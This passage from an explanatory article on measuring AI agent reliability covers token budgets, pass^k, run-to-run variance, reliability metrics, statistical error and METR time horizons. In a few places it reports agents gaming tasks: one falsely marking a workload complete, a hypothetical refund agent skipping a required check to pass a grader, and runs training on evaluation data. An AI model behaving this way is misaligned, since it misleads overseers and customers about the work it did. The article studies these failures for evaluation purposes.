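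METR notes that cost per success is the expected cost of getting one correct result by retrying, if the retries are independent. This assumes that someone can tell when a run has succeeded. If an agent issues a refund and the success goes undetected, retrying could pay the customer twice. Cost per success also hides differences between tasks, because retrying doesn't help with a ticket the agent can never solve.

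According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, cost per success is high at small token budgets because few runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows and more runs finish, then rises again as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and the security company Irregular found this U-shape on their harder tasks, and AISI suggests using the low point to choose a budget.

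That is good advice for a buyer, but a safety tester who stopped at the cheapest point could miss real capabilities. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run, so the expense comes from repeating many tasks many times.

### Runs that hit the limit

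When a limit stops a run, the evaluator should grade the state the agent left and count an unfinished task as a failure at that budget. The evaluator should also record which limit ended the run and how much of every other resource the agent had used. Leaving these runs out of the average would favor agents that take many unnecessary steps, because their worst runs would not count.

A technical fault is different from an agent reaching its limit. McFadyen and colleagues set a 90-minute timeout on each model call and repeated any run in which a call timed out. Evaluators should decide which faults justify a repeat before they see the scores, or they may allow more repeats for an agent they expect to do well.

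If an agent hasn't finished when it reaches a limit of 12 calls, the evaluator can't tell whether it would have finished on the thirteenth or never. Statisticians call such a result censored. Counting the runs that hit the limit doesn't show whether a higher limit would help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached a limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, while another did so in only 19%. Doubling the first model's budget made almost no difference.

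A much larger budget might still help. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that none of the tested models could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. The task is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Testing only at 2.5 million and 5 million tokens would have made it look impossible.

Some agents also fail with most of their budget left. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives agents 5 million tokens to build efficient solutions to large jobs. Removing this limit helped some agents substantially, but most still did worse than the underlying language model answering directly. One agent concluded that a workload of millions of items contained only 49. It answered those and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

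### Where larger budgets help

McFadyen and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of budgets. They used the same simple scaffold to test six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's data from two sets of cybersecurity tasks, which covered a partly different group of models. When a conversation grew too long, the scaffold replaced its older parts with a summary so that the agent could continue.

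| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Largest budget tested | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Still improving at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | No models |
| SWE-bench Pro (software changes) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some models |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six models |
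| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mainly newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Some models |
| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks | | 50 million | | All ten models |
| The Last Ones | | 100 million | | Three of five models |

The gain on TerminalBench is small mainly because the largest budget was only 1.37 times the usual one. If the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, a gain of 1.3 points over that range corresponds to about 9 points for a tenfold increase. HealthBench provides much stronger evidence of a plateau, because a budget more than 600 times the usual size added almost nothing to the score.

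McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as nearly flat if it is rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in the budget, or less than about 0.3 points over the last doubling. This test is too sensitive for FrontierMath. With only 12 tasks and five runs of each, a single late success adds 1.7 points, enough to make the curve count as rising.

Part of the measured gain also comes from extra guesses. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the curves show the score of the best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when agents could see whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 points when they couldn't. The smaller gain is more relevant because someone asking a real question usually doesn't know the answer. Even that gain assumes the person would pick the right submission. For code with reliable tests, repeated submissions are closer to normal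 use.

On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of points to the success rate, so each gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern for seven models on two simulated attacks, with no plateau. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that performance stops improving past a certain number of tokens. Both describe diminishing returns, but whether the gains eventually end depends on the task and the model.

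A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared 78 of its own tasks with 211 of METR's software tasks and found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person needs for the task. The token budget therefore greatly affects an agent's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. For the best models, AISI's estimate rises from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million.

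METR's own results show smaller gains from larger budgets. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. In another test, METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and found that raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. AISI finds that newer models gain more from larger budgets, so METR's use of earlier models may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because even Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was still improving at the end of the TerminalBench test.

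Curves can flatten for reasons other than the model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a separate cap on turns or time can create a false plateau when the token budget grows. Agents may also stop early. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a METR staff post by joelbkr, reports that several models on PostTrainBench stopped after about two to four hours although they had ten. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, scores from single attempts level off, but the best score from several attempts keeps rising. Agents can usually see their scores on these tasks, so a scaffold can make several attempts and keep the best.

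Rising curves can mislead too. METR found that some models' scores jumped just before the limit because a reminder prompted them to submit their work. In its training-speed experiment, METR plotted the best result so far, which can never get worse, so noise made GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appear to make progress. When METR measured their final programs again, the programs were no faster than the starting point.

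The largest projects need budgets far beyond what most benchmarks allow. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, tests whether agents can rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one with about 16,000 lines almost perfectly in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. Many software benchmarks cap spending at about $1 to $10 per run, so this run would have failed under their limits. MirrorCode's leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, but even that would have cut off an earlier run that lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

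A low limit can still help tell strong agents apart. If every agent would solve nearly every task with 50 million tokens, a smaller budget shows which ones work more efficiently. But this stops working once agents improve enough. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the longest tasks in its narrow cybersecurity suite with only 2.5 million tokens.

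### Telling agents their budget

METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget, because someone with a week plans differently from someone with a day, though it says the size of this effect is unclear. Recent experiments suggest that knowing the budget can help agents, but the benefit is uneven and depends on whether the agent can plan how to use it.

The simplest approach is to show the agent a counter. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) introduced Budget Tracker, which shows the agent before each step how many calls it has used and how many remain. The tracker also begins with advice on how to behave at different budget levels, so an improvement could come from the advice instead of the counter. An evaluator would have to test each separately to find out.

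*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) examines whether agents can calculate how many searches they have left. Some agents are shown this number. Others see only a total budget of $10,000, the price of a search and the number of searches so far. At $100 per search, for example, an agent that has made 40 searches can afford 60 more. The experiment varies the price from zero to $10,000, where the budget covers only one search across all 500 questions.

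Knowing its remaining budget helps an agent only if it can estimate how much it still needs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that frontier models struggle to predict their token use before they start a coding task. *BAGEN* (2026) tests estimates made during the run, when the agent has more information. The agent must say whether it can finish within the budget and, if so, give a range for the tokens it still needs. This skill is useful to test because an agent that recognizes it will run out can hand the task to a person while it still has calls left.

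The scaffold can also help manage the budget. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) adds one decision about how to spend the next part of the budget and another about whether refining the final answer is worth the risk. The method helped across four sets of questions, four budget levels and three models, but not uniformly. A larger budget wasn't always better, and the method couldn't repair an answer when the search had followed the wrong path.

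Another approach is to train agents to keep to a budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, the agent estimates how many tokens its next step will use. After the step, it receives the actual count and can adjust its plan.

Budget awareness could also make an agent behave worse. If the refund agent is told it has only five calls, it might skip the photo to save a call for updating the ticket. On a genuine claim, a grader that checks only the database would pass that run, and S(5) would rise. An evaluator testing a budget counter should therefore compare both rule violations and success rates with and without it.

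## Reliability over repeated runs and altered conditions

A single run, even with a large budget, shows only what the agent did once. The shop's agent might refund the cracked kettle correctly today but enter the wrong card tomorrow, or misread the same request when another customer words it differently. To learn how often the agent fails, an evaluator has to repeat each task under the same conditions, and then under slightly different ones.

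### At least one success, or all successes

Two measures summarize repeated runs. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, while τ-bench's pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each run at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code with reliable tests. pass^k suits the shop, which can't easily take back a wrong refund and needs every customer with the same problem to get the right result.

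Suppose agent A always succeeds on one task and succeeds half the time on another, while agent B succeeds 75% of the time on both.

| Agent | Average success rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | (1 + 0.94)/2 = 0.97 | (1 + 0.5⁴)/2 = 0.53 |
| B | 75% | 1 − 0.25⁴ = 0.996 | 0.75⁴ = 0.32 |

Agents A and B have the same average success rate, but the shop should prefer A because it can give A the kind of ticket A handles reliably and send the other kind to staff, whereas B could fail on any ticket.

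*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves more generally that when runs share a condition that affects their chance of success, such as task difficulty, pass^k is at least the average success rate raised to the power k. Evaluators therefore have to calculate pass^k for each task and average the results. Raising A's overall 75% success rate to the fourth power would give 0.32, which is far too low.

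In practice p is unknown. If c of n recorded runs at a task succeeded, the standard estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose four of five runs succeeded. Those five runs form ten pairs, and both runs succeeded in six of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. No pair contains two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that these formulas assume earlier runs leave nothing behind that affects later ones, which is another reason to reset the sandbox.

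A simpler estimate of pass^k raises the observed success rate to the power k. For four successes in five runs and k = 2, this gives 0.8² = 0.64. This estimate is slightly too high on average, because lucky samples raise it more than unlucky ones lower it. But the standard estimate is zero whenever there are fewer than k successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the paper on ThinkingBox-Bench, uses the simpler estimate for this reason. The two can differ a lot. With 20 runs and k = 20, a task with 19 successes scores 0 on the standard estimate and 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 on the simpler one. A published pass^k is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the number of runs, n, and the estimator.

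### Why identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies when the same setup is run repeatedly. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the combination.

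| Agent | pass^5 | Average success rate | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

If DeepSWE-preview had the same chance of success on every task, its pass^5 would be 0.344⁵, or about 0.5%. Its actual pass^5 is 15.5%, so it solves some tasks reliably and others only occasionally.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Identical runs can produce different text even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token. This happens partly because rounding errors change with how the server groups its requests. In one such pair of runs, the text was the same for 93 tokens, then one continued with a plan to search for a particular piece of code and the other with a plan to check the source code. In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put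 its patch in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

Setting the temperature to zero can also make the agent worse. It cut DeepSWE-preview's success rate in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behavior. It makes more sense to test the agent at the temperature it will run at in actual use and average over more runs.

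### Princeton's four dimensions and twelve metrics

Repeating identical runs tests only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to define four dimensions. Consistency means behaving the same way when conditions stay the same, and robustness means continuing to work well when they change. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, means that failures are rarely harmful.

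Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, what requests an agent will face, or what its normal operating conditions are. They offer their twelve metrics as a working substitute, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

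| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each action appears |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that differ between two runs' action sequences |
| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
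| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate, across groups of tasks with similar confidence |
| | Discrimination | The chance that a random success has higher confidence than a random failure |
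| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no rule violation |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations, in tasks that have any |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tickets and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing, so its confidence doesn't help the shop decide which tickets to check. The Brier score takes both into account.

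The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing in for predictability. Safety stays separate because an average can hide rare disasters. Its formula is

Safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm).

If 5% of tasks involve a violation and the average severity is 0.5, the safety score is 0.975, which is high but could still be unacceptable for a bank.

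Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set, after closing the leaks in their scaffold, and the 26 airline tasks in the cleaned version of τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported that setting.

They then changed the conditions. GPT-4o wrote five casual rewordings of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations such as "flight @ 11am". For the environment test, they changed formats but not meaning, so a tool might return "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". For the fault test, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a timeout, server error or similar fault. After each run, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the logs for rule violations.

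The fault test is much milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects the faults also retries the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. The agent therefore sees a fault in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls, so a high score is weak evidence in the dispute over whether agents tolerate faults.

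### What improved and what didn't

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. According to Princeton's online tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but in different orders, and their costs were hard to predict, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

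Most models scored near the maximum for robustness to faults and changed formats. Rewording the request made a bigger difference, particularly on GAIA. An agent in τ-bench has only a few tools to choose from, so a reworded request usually leads to the same actions. On the open web, a slightly different reading of the request can lead to completely different actions.

Rule violations were much rarer in recent models, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind. Calibration also improved, most clearly in Claude models, but most agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. On the tracker, the most accurate agent succeeds 80.0% of the time but has a discrimination score of only 0.54, so its confidence is almost useless for identifying wrong answers.

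Some of the improvement in calibration may come from higher accuracy. If an agent always reports 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 30% to 80%, its calibration score rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and its Brier score from 0.43 to 0.83, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish correct answers from mistakes. Benchmark errors can also distort these scores. Rabanser and colleagues found better predictability on the cleaned τ-bench airline set than on the full one, because a wrong answer key makes a justifiably confident agent look overconfident.

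The contrast between accuracy and reliability also depends on the scale. On the tracker, the least reliable agent has 16.7% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.69, and the most reliable has 74.6% and 0.87. Accuracy rises far more than reliability in raw scores, but the two gains are closer when measured by the remaining distance to a perfect score, which is 70% smaller for accuracy and 58% smaller for reliability. Reliability probably does lag behind, but the size of the lag partly reflects the choice of metrics.

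The study also has narrower limits, including its use of one scaffold per benchmark and of a language model to judge safety. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that running agents at temperature zero may overstate the reliability of those that perform best at a higher temperature.

### An error in the consistency formula

The first version of the study calculated outcome consistency differently. Princeton's methodology page gives the original formula for each task, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, as

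1 − s²/[p(1 − p)],

with any negative result set to zero. Here s² is the sample variance, which divides by K − 1 instead of K, where K is the number of runs. For outcomes that are either 0 or 1, s² always equals p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1). With five runs the fraction is therefore 1.25 for any mixture of successes and failures, and the formula gives −0.25, which becomes zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times.

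| Successes in five runs | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

Princeton explains the correction as replacing the sample variance with the variance actually observed in the runs, p(1 − p). That change alone would not have been enough, because p(1 − p) divided by itself is 1, and every mixed task would still score zero. The corrected formula also needs a fixed denominator, 0.25, which is the largest possible variance for a pass-or-fail outcome:

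1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)².

The new scale is smooth, but an agent that succeeds by chance half the time still averages above zero. In five runs, it will sometimes get four or five matching results, so its average score is 0.2. Princeton reasonably uses the metric to describe the runs it observed, but this average depends on the number of runs, so scores from studies with different numbers of runs aren't directly comparable.

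### Consistent failure

The corrected formula gives the same score to an agent that succeeds 10% of the time and one that succeeds 90% of the time. On Princeton's tracker, an agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one with 71.1% accuracy has 0.71. The silent agent from τ-bench would get the maximum score of 1.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests medical reasoning over patient records, reports how often all k runs reach the same verdict. It splits that figure into pass^k, the share of cases where every run is correct, and the share where every run agrees on a wrong verdict.

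Recent models still make repeated errors. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests decisions in multistage analytical tasks. On its "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the failures recurred across attempts. A developer can reproduce a consistent failure and try to fix it, though for a customer it is no better than any other failure.

### Two objections

Reliability is worth measuring separately because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, as A and B do, and only A's failures are easy to plan around. One objection is that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent with perfect accuracy is perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect.

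The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)², apart from rounding. This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, so equally accurate agents can still differ widely in consistency. It rises to 0.96 at 99% accuracy, where a separate consistency score adds very little information.

In *New Paper*, an essay on the study's first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss this as one way they could be wrong. They think high-stakes autonomous work needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being a concern, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. They also concede that slower progress isn't necessarily slow, since a straight line through their first results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect progress to be linear,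 because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool shouldn't produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that can take several routes may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can reweight or leave out any metric that conflicts with their purpose. That works for the individual metrics, but it weakens the case for an overall score that gives every agent credit for repeating the same steps. The shop probably doesn't care whether its agent reads the policy or the order first, as long as it reads both before issuing a refund.

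### Tasks as clusters

Repeated runs can lead evaluators to overstate the precision of their results. If an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each, the evaluator has 400 results but only 20 tasks. All runs of one task share its difficulty, so they provide little evidence of how the agent would do on other tasks.

Suppose there are M tasks with N runs each. For an estimate of performance on similar tasks in general, the variance of the average score is

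V = τ²/M + w/(MN),

where τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities between tasks and w is the average of p(1 − p) within tasks. The standard error is the square root of V. More runs shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) reports a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, in which the average score was 48%. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct standard error was 7.3 points. The 95% interval is therefore about 34% to 63%, rather than 43% to 53%.

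In their simulation, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so τ² is 1/12 and w is 1/6. The formula then gives the expected standard error for other designs:

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 20 runs each | 400 | 6.8 points |
| 20 tasks, 100 runs each | 2,000 | 6.5 points |
| 100 tasks, 4 runs each | 400 | 3.5 points |

Running the same tasks five times as often barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 400 runs over more tasks halves it. Under the same assumption about difficulty, Miller calculates that a second run of each task reduces the variance by a third and four runs reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

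The simplest correct method is to average the runs of each task and calculate the standard error from those averages. If the tasks come in groups, such as ten tickets written from one template, the standard error should be clustered by group instead of by task. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering by passage made the standard error three times as large.

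An evaluator who cares only about the tasks in the test can ignore the first term. If the shop receives only 20 kinds of ticket and has tested them all, it can make the estimate as precise as it wants by adding runs. Running each of Princeton's 26 airline tasks five times gives 130 results per agent, but conclusions about customer service in general are still based on only 26 tasks. The study's error bars show one standard error in each direction, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

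### How many runs separate two close agents

For two agents tested on the same fixed set of tasks, a common approximation is

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²,

where n is the number of times each agent has to run the whole benchmark, σ is the standard deviation of its score between those runs, and δ is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

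Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median σ of 1.5 points. They calculated that detecting a 5-point difference takes 2 runs of the benchmark per agent, a 2-point difference takes 9, and a 1-point difference takes 36. On 500 tasks, 36 runs for each of two agents means 36,000 attempts, and the result still applies only to those 500 tasks.

To account for the choice of tasks, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends comparing two agents task by task. The same tasks tend to be hard for both agents, so much of the variation cancels out. Across a very large number of model pairs, Wang found that with one run per task, the standard error of the difference is roughly √[a(1 − a)/M], where a is one agent's success rate and M is the number of tasks. For a success rate of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a gap needs to be about 3.5 points to be statistically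 significant. On 50 tasks, it needs to be about 11 points.

Comparing models task by task and averaging over repeated runs work best together. Wang estimates that telling a typical pair of models apart on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, requires a gap of 11 points with neither method, 8 with either one, and 2 to 4 with both.

The same approach works for reliability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts the tasks that an agent solves in every run, and tests whether a change to the agent moved more tasks into that group than out of it. A second test uses the number of successes per task, so it can also detect an improvement from one success to two. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered standard errors and task-by-task comparisons, and corrects for testing many pairs at once. This correction matters on leaderboards because, among 15 equally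 good agents, about five of the 105 pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level by chance.

Results are even noisier when a company tests agents for one particular job. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Results typically varied more between runs of the same combination than the averages varied between combinations. In comparisons of two agents on the same model with three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

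Keeping the best program from three attempts that followed the rules reliably beat making a single attempt. The check for rule violations has to come before the selection, because ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

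## Reliability on long tasks

The ticket for the cracked kettle took six tool calls. Suppose the shop now asks its agent to check a month of refunds against the payment records and correct every mismatch, which takes 100 steps. In the simplest model, each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and the agent can't repair any error. The chance that the whole task succeeds is then

P = pⁿ.

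| Success rate per step | 6 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.1% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

These two agents score about the same on a six-step test but far apart on a 100-step test. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets an agent take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

The steps in a real task depend on each other. A wrong order number can stay in the conversation and reappear in later steps, and an agent can more easily overlook an instruction in a long conversation. If the error rate is 1% for the first 50 steps and 2% for the last 50, the chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.98⁵⁰, or 22%. An evaluator who measured the 1% rate on short tasks and assumed it held for all 100 steps would have predicted 37%.

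Agents are more likely to finish long tasks if they can correct their own errors. With a 1% error rate per step, an agent has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten errors before they do any harm, only 0.1% of steps have an uncorrected error, and the chance rises to 90%.

Dependence can also raise the success rate. Suppose the agent makes no errors on half of these jobs and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, because those records use a format it misreads. The average error rate is still 1%, but the success rate is (1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2, or 57%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. The average error rate per step therefore isn't enough to predict an agent's success rate on long tasks.

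### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, rather than by counting steps. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt each task under roughly the same conditions as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 set. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate.

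Each agent makes six runs at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the curve gives 50%. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

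The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work without help. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By this standard, the shop's refund check is a long task only if decisions about one refund affect later ones.

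### The latest figures and their uncertainty

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the task set had few very long tasks, the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses, and the best agents already passed nearly everything. If an agent rarely fails, the data can't show well where its success rate would drop to 50%. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set.

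In November, METR published new results on much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The report, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. The long-run doubling time in METR's January release (METR, 2026) was 196.5 days, or a bit under fourfold per year. Cotra's January forecast of the time horizon at the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40, so a work week is already near the 80th percentile.

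The new tasks help with the shortage of long ones, but most of their human completion times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) uses METR's data to show how much this could matter. Including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of one 40-hour week could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

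The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. This is expected because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 amounts to only about four months of progress. The trend would be wrong if the error differed between short and long tasks, for example if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

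Equal jumps on the chart may not mean equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for 26 models, without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the time humans need. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did. They also warn that there is no particular reason for longer tasks to follow the pattern of shorter ones, so extending the trend to tasks lasting weeks or months is risky.

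### Clean tasks and ordinary work

Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria that software can check. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

The November tests included some tasks whose results are harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was clearly below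 it. There are only a few of these tasks, so it is hard to estimate a trend.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the internal time horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about 9 minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, respectively.

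The size of the gap is less certain than these figures suggest. Naam's comparison infers the longer horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index, not from METR's measurements. The tasks also differ, because staff at an AI company know its code and choose which tasks to hand over, while METR's professionals start with little context. Even so, the direction of the gap agrees with what METR says about messy work. The shop shouldn't assume that its agent can handle a week of bookkeeping just because GPT-6 Astra can handle a week-long programming task.

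### Is there a constant chance of failure?

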